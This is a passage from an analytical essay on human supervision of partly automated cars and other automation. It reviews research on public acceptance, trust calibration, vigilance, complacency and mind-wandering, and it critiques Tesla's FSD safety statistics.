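Most of these surveys measured comfort or willingness but did not establish the reasons for them. The obvious reason is safety, since people may expect a human to prevent accidents or wrong diagnoses. A supervisor cannot prevent failures over which he has only nominal command. But safety is probably not the only reason. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human and only 26% for one by a computer, although the researchers stated the same accuracy for both. Some participants may not have believed the figure, or may have thought a computer would overlook what was particular about them.

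People may also want someone to answer for harm. A nominal commander can apologise, lose his job or stand trial. But he cannot properly explain a failure he had no means of seeing, and it may be unfair to hold him to account. If the injured person mainly wants compensation, a company can pay it even if no human was in command.

It is easier to provide a person who can hear an appeal than one who can intervene instantly, because an appeal allows time to review the decision. Suppose a doctor signs off two hundred machine readings in a day and is only nominally in command of most of them. When a patient questions one, the doctor can re-examine the scan and take effective command of that decision, provided he can still read a scan unaided and may overrule the machine. Patients seem to value having someone to talk to. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, focus group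 participants rated their comfort with AI in the review of radiology images at 4.00 out of 5, but gave only 1.68 to an AI-generated human replacing the physician to deliver a new diagnosis. A passenger cannot appeal to anyone in the last second before a collision, though he can ask an operator to stop the vehicle earlier if he feels uneasy.

Some people may simply want the person in charge to share the risk. A pilot normally has the same interest in landing safely as his passengers, even while he is asleep, so a nominal commander fully meets this wish if he is on board. A remote operator does not, which may partly explain why the Eurobarometer respondents were so much less comfortable with one. But sharing the risk makes the journey safer only if the commander can act to reduce it. He must also want to survive, and the Germanwings pilot did not.

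### Does public reassurance justify keeping the human?

Public acceptance counts for something even when the human adds nothing to the safety of the machine, because people get no benefit from a vehicle they refuse to board. If a self-driving bus is safer than the cars its passengers would otherwise drive, and they will board only if there is an operator, his presence could save lives by getting them out of their cars, even if he never prevents an accident. People who bear a risk should also have some say in its terms, and many of them want a human in command.

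This reassurance is misleading where supervision does not work. If a passenger boards because an operator is watching, but the operator cannot react in time to serious failures, the ride is in effect unsupervised. In the Eurobarometer survey, 75% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with an unsupervised ride. The interviewers did not tell them how often an operator would catch an error, and Chen and Cui's participants had no such figure for doctors, who sometimes follow a machine's wrong recommendation. The surveys are better evidence that people want effective supervision than that they want a person present even if he can do little to help. A company that can point to an operator may also face less pressure to install better safeguards.

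Defenders of keeping a human in command can reply that having someone who is answerable is valuable apart from catching errors. The patients in the radiology focus groups wanted the physician to remain responsible for the diagnosis, which would make sense even if the physician hardly ever corrected the machine. Even when errors are rare, a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis may want someone who owes her an explanation and has to give it in person.

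The reply is a good one, but it does not justify every supervisor. To answer properly for a system, a person has to understand it and have had a real choice about its use, which is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. A medical director who chose the algorithm and can withdraw it may be better placed to answer for its errors than a doctor who signs off its readings at speed. The manager who put the bus on the road may likewise have more to answer for than the operator on board. The person who answers for a system needs power over it, but need not be the one watching it run. If the company puts its operator forward instead, the public may blame the wrong person.

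Public acceptance is a good reason to keep a human in place if people would still want one after learning what he can and cannot do. Researchers could test this by asking people about the same bus twice, once describing an operator as "supervising" it and once stating accurately how often he could prevent a crash. Some of the demand would probably remain, since passengers may well want someone on board who can stop the bus, open the doors and call an ambulance, even if they know he could not have prevented a crash.

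## How trust grows and when it is warranted

Bus passengers could judge how far to rely on the operator if they knew how often he could prevent a crash. Supervisors need the same kind of knowledge about the machine, and they get it mostly by using it. They learn a good deal this way about how the machine behaves on an ordinary day, but little about how often it fails dangerously.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

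Trust is the belief that a system will serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the act of leaving a task to the system. Both often accompany acceptance, but not always. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses interviews with users of the beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly, and felt very safe for that reason. This driver accepted the system and relied on it to brake, but the feeling of safety came more from being ready to override the car than from trusting it. Another driver thought that Autopilot could probably brake faster than a person, yet insisted on using his own judgement of the situation.

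In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe a chain in which experience and hearsay give a person beliefs about a system, those beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and the person acts on those intentions if circumstances allow. They call trust an attitude because it is an emotional evaluation of the beliefs. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators' workload and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. GM's mileage figures for Super Cruise therefore measure reliance and are only indirect evidence of trust.

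### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. A driver with poor resolution trusts a car that errs once a month almost as much as one that errs once in ten years.

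Specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments, matters at least as much to a supervisor. A driver may have good reason to trust his car to keep its lane on a dry motorway, but much less reason to trust it to interpret a junction correctly when low sun is shining into its cameras. If he trusts it moderately in both cases, his trust may be right on average, but he may still look away at the wrong time.

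Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classify the resulting behaviour as misuse or disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would help. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

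According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the real danger is. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one drive in 1,000. A warning system always detects it, but also sounds by mistake on one drive in 100. Over 1,000 drives, the driver hears about eleven warnings, ten of them false. The driver learns that the alarm is nearly always wrong, even though the designer sees an error rate of only 1%.

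Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate functions without considering the effect on the people involved. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge described. This can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's apparent carelessness may result from careless design.

Making people more suspicious may not help them catch automation failures. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised researchers, and it comes from a single experiment. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. In driving research, *The more you know* (Kraus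 et al., 2019) likewise suggests calibrated trust as a benchmark for design. A carmaker could not meet that benchmark simply by raising or lowering trust.

### What 500 clean trips prove

Suppose that a partly automated car makes a critical error, one that will cause a crash unless the driver intervenes, on one trip in 2,000. Suppose also that each trip is independent of the others. The chance that a driver meets no such error in 500 trips, roughly a year of commuting, is

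(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

About 78% of drivers will therefore go a year without a critical error, and they can truthfully tell their friends that the car has never put them in danger. But if a million people drive this car, they will make 500 million trips that year and meet about 250,000 critical errors, all of which will be in the manufacturer's records if those are complete.

A driver can also use his clean record to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the car fails on a fraction *p* of trips, the chance of 500 clean ones is (1 − *p*)^500, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.006. After a year of clean commuting, he can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the car fails on fewer than about 0.6% of trips, or one in 167. He cannot tell whether he has the car in the example or one that fails almost twelve times as often. To establish that the rate is below one in 2,000,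 he would need about 6,000 clean trips, or twelve years of commuting, and he could have to start again after a software update. By the same arithmetic, five clean uses, about as many as the Darmstadt drivers had before they reported much greater trust in Drive Pilot, rule out only failure rates above 45% per use.

Real failures cluster in particular conditions, such as odd junctions, low sun or roadworks. Clean trips are therefore even weaker evidence about new conditions, and a driver can infer little about another road from a clean record on one commute. Minor errors such as late braking or a wobble in the lane are much more common than critical errors, and they can show him where the system is weak if he takes them as warnings. But after a dozen easy corrections, he may instead conclude that he is good at correcting the car.

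Trust can rest on more than a clean record. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for it: performance, which is what the system has done; process, which is how it works; and purpose, which is what its designers built it for and whether the person is using it for that. The Darmstadt drivers could reasonably take some comfort from German authorities' approval of Drive Pilot, just as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job. For rare failures, a supervisor has to rely on evidence from others in this way, because he needs figures from the whole fleet, broken down by the conditions he drives in, and cannot collect them himself.

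### Whether instruction can offset experience

An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, published in 2026, tested whether a short briefing could change the trust that drivers develop through use. The researchers randomly assigned 55 licensed drivers who had never used a Level 2 system to one of three scripted briefings of about five minutes. One gave the bare minimum that a manual might contain, one explained how the system senses the road and controls the car, and one stressed the conditions in which it may stop working. The drivers then had a short practice run and a 15-minute automated motorway drive in a moving simulator. At the end, the car ahead braked harder than the automation could, and the system asked the driver to take over.

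Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points. The averages were:

| Briefing | Drivers | Before briefing | After briefing | After practice | After main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 20 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| How it works | 15 | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Where it may fail | 20 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Trust rose in all three groups, with time accounting for about 9% of the variation in ratings (p < 0.001). The type of briefing made no detectable difference to that rise (its interaction with time accounted for 0.7% of the variation, p = 0.51). Drivers who had just heard about the system's limits trusted it slightly more than before, and their trust rose the most over the session. With 15 to 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of education, but there was no sign that education offset the effect of exposure.

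Most of the increase in trust came with the practice run, before the long drive. The drivers gave their final rating after an emergency that the automation could not handle, and their trust hardly changed. Perhaps they felt that a system that warned them in time had done its job. They could not know how often it would fail to warn them, and the ratings cannot show whether their trust was well calibrated.

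Drivers whose trust had grown more also reported more mind-wandering, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.30, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.52). The researchers asked about mind-wandering only once, after the drive, so they could not show that attention fell as trust rose. Causation might also run the other way, since a driver who daydreams for a quarter of an hour without harm has some reason to trust the car more.

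Education had a narrower benefit. Drivers who had learned how the system works looked longer at the car's displays and took over in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers who had learned where it may fail. The minimal group's median of 2.7 seconds did not differ reliably from either. These differences are small and call for caution, partly because the published table lists 21 reaction times for a group of 20 people. The researchers suggest that drivers who had heard about rain and fog may have waited for bad weather as the sign of trouble, but the simulated motorway had none.

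### Who is doing what after an intervention

Well-calibrated trust in a car's automated steering does not help a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off. Researchers call this mode confusion and first studied it in airliners, whose autopilots have many modes. Partly automated cars have fewer modes, but their makers have not agreed on what should happen when the driver touches a control.

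For *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents imagined that they had braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator while the automation was on, and said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the steering, the distance to the car ahead and the speed. The researchers compared the answers about Level 2 automation with the owner's manuals of nine brands.

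| Driver's action at Level 2 | Said driver steers | Said driver keeps distance | Said driver controls speed | What the nine brands' cars do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 76.9% | 84.8% | 87.4% | All stop controlling speed and distance |
| Turns the wheel | 93.9% | 47.1% | 46.1% | All keep controlling speed and distance; five stop steering |
| Presses the accelerator | 44.4% | 73.0% | 86.4% | About half keep controlling speed and distance |

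Roughly half the respondents expected to control speed and distance themselves after turning the wheel, which was not true of any of the nine brands. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so respondents seem to have been fairly sure of their answers. Some errors can do more harm than others. A driver who wrongly thinks he has taken over the speed may be startled when the car accelerates back to its set speed, but if he wrongly thinks the car is still steering, no one is steering it.

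Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question. Many lane-keeping systems only nudge the wheel, so a respondent could reasonably say that the driver "mainly" steers even with the system on. Only 229 respondents had experience with both speed and steering automation, and they may have been describing their own cars correctly. But experience with one brand can mislead a driver in another. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reports the same inconsistency among newer systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car.

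Respondents would rely on the car more at Level 3. If they braked, 48% expected it to keep steering, compared with 23% at Level 2. More than 99% would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention at Level 2, but at Level 3, 34% would not after braking and 23% would not even after turning the wheel. Respondents agreed much more about what happens after a takeover request. Fewer than one in ten thought the car would keep any of the three tasks, though 5% would still not hold the wheel. Kim and colleagues propose that every automated function should switch off after such a request. This would give drivers one simple rule, but a driver who missed the request would have no help from the car.

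### Feeling in control and being in control

Suryana and colleagues searched the 99 usable interviews from the Tesla study for passages in which a driver mentioned braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to words about safety or trust. For each passage, they judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, as a partial test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

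The car had done what the driver wanted in 41 of the 54 passages in which drivers felt safe, and in none of the 37 in which they felt unsafe. The second result is partly to be expected, because drivers explaining why they felt unsafe will usually name something the car did wrong. The other 13 safe passages are more informative, because the drivers felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could step in easily. One said that when the car was slow to brake for a stop sign, they simply braked themselves, and that they had never felt unsafe. Others deferred to the car. One was puzzled by its choice of lane, saw ten seconds later that the lane was faster, and came to think of its decisions as clever.

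A driver can feel more in control of an automated car than he is. If he brakes in time for a stop sign when the car fails to, he learns that he can catch its mistakes. That is true only of slow, visible mistakes, but he may be just as confident of catching a sudden swerve. A driver who defers to the car's lane choices becomes less likely to intervene each time an odd manoeuvre turns out well, and a dangerous manoeuvre may at first look no different from the harmless ones.

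Drivers may also have more command than they feel they have. Several felt unsafe when the car accelerated too slowly to match the traffic around it. This can be dangerous, but a driver who notices it can usually press the accelerator. The researchers interviewed only members of Tesla's test programme and had no data from the cars, so they cannot say how often either mismatch occurs on the road. But the interviews do show that a driver's sense of safety is a poor measure of what he could have prevented.

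### Names and marketing

Many people form an idea of a system before they use it, and its name is one of the first things they learn. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each respondent answered questions about two randomly chosen names without hearing the brands or any description, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Bystanders have filmed drivers asleep in moving Teslas, and 6% of respondents thought it safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems. These percentages are from InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*.

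The answers about hands-free driving were nearly the reverse of the truth. Super Cruise was designed for it, while Autopilot required hands on the wheel. IIHS's president conceded in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* that this requirement was clear in Tesla's manual, but the message had not reached everyone.

The survey assigned names to respondents at random, so the differences are good evidence that the name itself matters, though some respondents will have recognised Autopilot and thought of Tesla's reputation. Tesla objected, in a statement to Digital Trends, that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. That is a fair point about what owners believe. However, IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a later survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise,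 ProPILOT and Autopilot, and found that many of them made the same mistake. Those users had experience of the cars and also knew the names, so the later survey cannot separate the effect of marketing from that of design or experience.

The Japanese experiment suggests that what people hear beforehand matters less once they have driven the car. A system's name may still affect who tries it and on which roads. Owners also hear the name every day, whereas the participants heard their briefing only once. In 2025 a judge in California found Tesla's original name, Full Self-Driving Capability, "unambiguously false", and the company now adds the word "Supervised". The naming survey dates from 2018, so it cannot show whether the added word has changed how anyone drives.

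### An expert's crash

Raffi Krikorian had run Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when an automated car made a mistake, so the name of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system could hardly have misled him. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Krikorian (2026) describes a crash in his own Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area while he was taking his son to a Scout meeting with Full Self-Driving on. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and his children were unharmed.

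Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and had driven the route hundreds of times. By his account, the system had driven without fault for three years, and he had come to monitor the car instead of steering it. His story is consistent with trust growing over many trips without a fault, and it suggests that knowing about overtrust may not be enough to prevent it. But it is one man's recollection, based partly on what his son saw. Krikorian does not know what the system was doing just before the crash and does not claim that it caused the crash. His own turn of the wheel may have helped or made things worse.

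The driver in the crash at first used Full Self-Driving by default only on highways, where lane markings are clear and traffic is predictable. Then he tried it on a local road, it worked well enough, and he kept using it there.

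## Why people stop watching a system that rarely fails

A driver who uses automation on new roads because it has worked so far may also watch those roads less closely. His attention can fail in at least three ways, with different causes. Vigilance, which is sustained attention to a process where important events are rare, tends to decline the longer a person watches. Complacency, or reduced checking, grows with the system's good record. In mind-wandering, a person's thoughts leave the task, often while his eyes stay on it. A rest break may restore vigilance but won't help a driver who has concluded that checking is pointless.

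### Vigilance and the clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory for *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each participant spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key in response. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each half-hour after that.

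Psychologists still disagree about why people stop watching a system that rarely fails. Some think continuous watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Others think the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention. People may also adjust to how rarely anything happens. For example, people asked to press a key when a pointer jumps may, after a long run of single steps, expect another one and want stronger evidence before they press. They then miss more jumps even if they see the pointer as clearly as before.

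Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention comes from this line of research, but her wording is stronger than Mackworth's result. His participants still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in their second hour. They were also looking for a brief event that left no trace, whereas a driver has a few seconds to notice a car drifting slowly out of its lane.

### Complacency and steady automation

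*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) reports an experiment using a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which participants were supposed to notice and correct. For one group the system's reliability stayed the same, while for the other it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The first group detected about 33% of the failures, and the second detected 82%.

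When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, even when the automation's reliability was constant. They could evidently see a failure when they looked, but with three tasks they looked elsewhere. Each glance at a gauge takes a moment away from steering, and people have little reason to look when the system behaves steadily. Even at its best, the automation in this experiment missed one fault in eight, which makes it far less reliable than any system a carmaker could sell.

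A Level 2 driver has no assigned task besides supervising the car, but he may use a phone or eat. If he checks the road less often after a year without trouble, he may be responding sensibly to the failure rate he has seen. His mistake is to treat that rate as the true one, because a car could complete 500 trips without failing and still be much more dangerous than that record suggests. Complacency in this sense concerns how often he checks. It differs from automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's recommendation without weighing the other available evidence.

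### Mind-wandering in the cockpit

Pilots have more training in monitoring than almost anyone, so for *Vigilance Impossible*, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler (2015) observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in a simulator. Unlike Mackworth's participants, the pilots did not get worse over a long watch. They missed things mostly after other tasks had interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, they reported a great deal of mind-wandering. They often waited until they had nothing to check before letting their minds wander, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things then too.

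When a task demands little attention, people start thinking about their plans or worries and take in less of what is in front of them. This mind-wandering is hard to prevent because people often don't choose to do it or notice that they are doing it. Other work also causes a supervisor to miss things, but removing that work gives him more time to daydream.

Mind-wandering is hard to detect from outside. A camera can catch a complacent driver looking at his phone, but a driver who is thinking about his mortgage may be looking straight at the road. Eye-tracking shows where he is looking. He has to look at most hazards to notice them, but looking at one does not prove that he has noticed it. Researchers can use questionnaires to learn what drivers were thinking about, but the answers depend on people remembering when their minds drifted.

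### Drivers who crashed into what they were looking at

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied how to keep drivers engaged when automation is highly reliable but imperfect. At Volvo Cars, they had 76 people drive an automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes behind another vehicle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the path ahead and hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

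Victor and colleagues found that 21 of 76 drivers using driving automation (28%) crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own duties. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond any sooner.

Many of these drivers probably saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it, so none of the three failures of attention quite describes them. The researchers concluded that a driver who looks at the threat is not engaged unless he also understands that he needs to act. These drivers resemble the Tesla driver who watched his car make a puzzling lane change and came to think it clever. A driver who waits for the car to brake uses up the time he has to avoid the crash, even if he has the information and skill to do so.

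The crash rate might well be lower on a public road. People on a test track may assume that nobody will let them hit anything hard, and a driver who recognises a garbage bag may not think it worth swerving for. But a stationary car is a realistic hazard, and the study shows that even when a system succeeds in directing a driver's gaze, that gaze is weak evidence that the driver will respond.

### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

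Laboratory and test-track sessions last an hour or two. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer field trial in the Boston area, in which researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and drivers could use it as they liked. Analysts used camera recordings to code what the drivers did on motorways and similar roads.

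The analysts counted a driver as distracted if he was handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. Two software updates interrupted the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering engaged on more stretches of road. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

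| Group | Distracted, manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

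At first, drivers in groups A and B were distracted for less of the time with Pilot Assist than when driving themselves. In the second fortnight, their distraction with the system on was more than three times as high as in the first, as one would expect if people watch a new system closely and then relax. In group A, the share of time with both hands off the wheel also rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. From the beginning, drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist.

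The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes, so 24.7% is roughly nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on activities such as eating and grooming. One or two long meals could account for much of that time. The rise in overall distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

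IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, this was not true of groups A and B. When each fortnight is weighted by hours driven, group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% without, and group B for about 11% and 12%. The evidence for a general effect is therefore the change over time in those two groups and the high level of distraction in group C.

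Group C differed from the others in several ways besides its software. The researchers had begun recruiting people by their highway mileage, and this group drove more than twice as long as either of the others. Its training also stressed the benefits of the automation rather than its limits, which the earlier training had stressed. In the version published in 2025, Reagan and colleagues suggest that driving a lot where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner. That fits the experiments on complacency, but the trial cannot separate this effect from the effects of the other differences. Drivers may also have switched on Pilot Assist because they wanted to eat or use a phone, in which case the distraction was partly a reason for using the automation.

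### Evidence that drivers stay alert

The best-known contrary evidence comes from another MIT project. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman, Daniel Brown and colleagues (2019) recorded drivers in 21 Teslas over about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on. Drivers turned Autopilot off nearly 19,000 times, and the researchers judged that almost half of these were responses to tricky situations. The researchers found that drivers noticed such situations and took over in time, and called this functional vigilance. A driver can be functionally vigilant without watching constantly if he pays attention when it matters, much as Casner and Schooler's pilots tried to do.

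The study's strengths are that it covered thousands of takeovers and that people were driving their usual trips with no experimenter in the car. But it included only cases in which the driver took over, so it would miss a hazard that the driver never noticed and that happened to pass without harm. The drivers had also agreed to have cameras in their cars, and may have been more careful or more interested in the technology than most owners.

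The study covered too few miles to show much about serious crashes. By the same arithmetic as for clean trips earlier, 112,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above about one per 37,000 miles. Tesla's own figures for manual driving imply about one airbag crash per two million miles, so Autopilot could have made such crashes many times more common and still produced none in the study.

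Autopilot's faults may have kept these drivers alert, as Fridman and colleagues suggested. The drivers had to respond to a tricky situation about once every 13 miles, which regularly reminded them that the system could fail. The people in the 1993 simulation also watched more closely when reliability varied. The study is therefore decent evidence that drivers can supervise a system that often needs their help, but weaker evidence that they can supervise one that needs it once a year.

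Other studies are less favourable. Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which people using partial automation spent more time looking down or inside the car. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier interviews with Autopilot users that describe "passenger-like viewing behaviours" after long use.

Tesla has more recent evidence that drivers stay alert. *Article 39*, its file of evidence for European regulators, reports that its monitoring system recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) and 1.34 in manual driving. The system had issued a distraction warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million automated lane changes. This suggests that most drivers were at least looking where they should, though 2.5% is still about 13 million lane changes. Tesla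 did not control for the time of day, which greatly affects fatigue, and its cameras cannot detect daydreaming.

### Could driving be safer with less attention?

Suppose attention does fall. Defenders of supervised automation can reply that people need to watch less if the car makes fewer mistakes. Leaving aside crashes that nobody in the car could prevent, the number of crashes while the system is on is

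crashes = dangerous errors by the car × share of them the driver fails to correct.

If a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver misses 1% of them, there will be one crash per million miles. Suppose an update cuts the errors to ten and the driver becomes less attentive. If he now misses 5%, crashes fall by half, but if he misses 20%, they double. Fewer errors can therefore make up for less attention, but whether they do in a given car depends on whether the error rate falls by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate rises. To judge safety, the result should be compared with the same person driving the same trips himself, with the same emergency braking switched on.

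For older systems, the insurance data give little support to the reply. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, compared claims for vehicles with different equipment (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction in these claims grew from 13% to 25% with adaptive cruise control, but adding the Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction. An early HLDI bulletin had reported a more favourable result for ProPILOT, but that result rested on fewer than 9,000 insured vehicle years and was not statistically significant, as IIHS acknowledged.

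Insurance claims data mix motorway crashes with car-park dents, so they could hide a benefit on the roads where people use these systems. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore compared police-reported crashes by type of road. On motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with emergency braking alone. But they had 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT, so something other than the automation was probably responsible. Rogues with ProPILOT tended to have better headlights, and on motorways their advantage in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark.

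Neither study had data on whether the system was on at the time of a crash, which makes a real benefit easy to miss. If a driver uses automation for 10% of his miles and it halves his risk on them, his total risk falls by only about 5%. The vehicles also date from 2013 to 2019. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from those systems as people used them, but they do not show whether a newer system is safer per mile.

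### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla knows when its system is on, and its claims are much bolder. In 2025 its executives said FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, a figure the company later changed to seven. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says this is the federal source closest in severity to its own data. But the same source also records airbag deployments, and when a University of Michigan statistician used those for Reuters, the tenfold gap shrank to about threefold.

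Even the threefold figure overstates what FSD contributes. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of nearly every make have features that prevent crashes. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas the US government requires carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. The company's estimate that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year assumes that every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, would be replaced by a Tesla that is seven times safer. Tesla nevertheless used its safety statistics to help win approval in the Netherlands, according to The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026).

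Koopman concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that nothing useful follows from the claims Tesla published in late 2025. That is fair for the comparison with the average American vehicle. The European file contains a better comparison, between FSD and manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. These are the file's rates of airbag crashes in North America from January to October 2025.

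| Type of road | FSD, crashes per million miles | Manual driving, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector (through streets in towns) | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

These differences are too large and consistent to be chance, and drivers who were dangerously inattentive on every trip would be unlikely to produce them. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they seem to choose easier roads. Highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. The crash rate with FSD is 61% lower if one ignores the type of road, but 49% lower if manual driving is adjusted to FSD's mix of roads. This adjustment removes a fifth of the apparent benefit, though it sorts roads into only four rough classes. Tesla concedes that it has not controlled for weather,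 lighting, congestion or the complexity of the driving situation.

Such choices can make automation appear to improve safety when it has no effect. Imagine 100 million miles driven on one type of road. Of these, 80 million are easy, with 0.1 crashes per million miles, and 20 million are hard, with one crash per million. Drivers use automation for 50 million of the easy miles, and it doesn't change the crash rate. Five crashes will happen with automation on and 23 in the other 50 million miles, so automation will appear to prevent 78% of crashes.

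The cars may differ too. Tesla limited the FSD group to vehicles with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but the manual group covers so many miles that it must include many older Teslas. But nobody has shown that these biases account for the whole difference. FSD could be considerably safer per mile than the same people driving themselves, or no safer at all.

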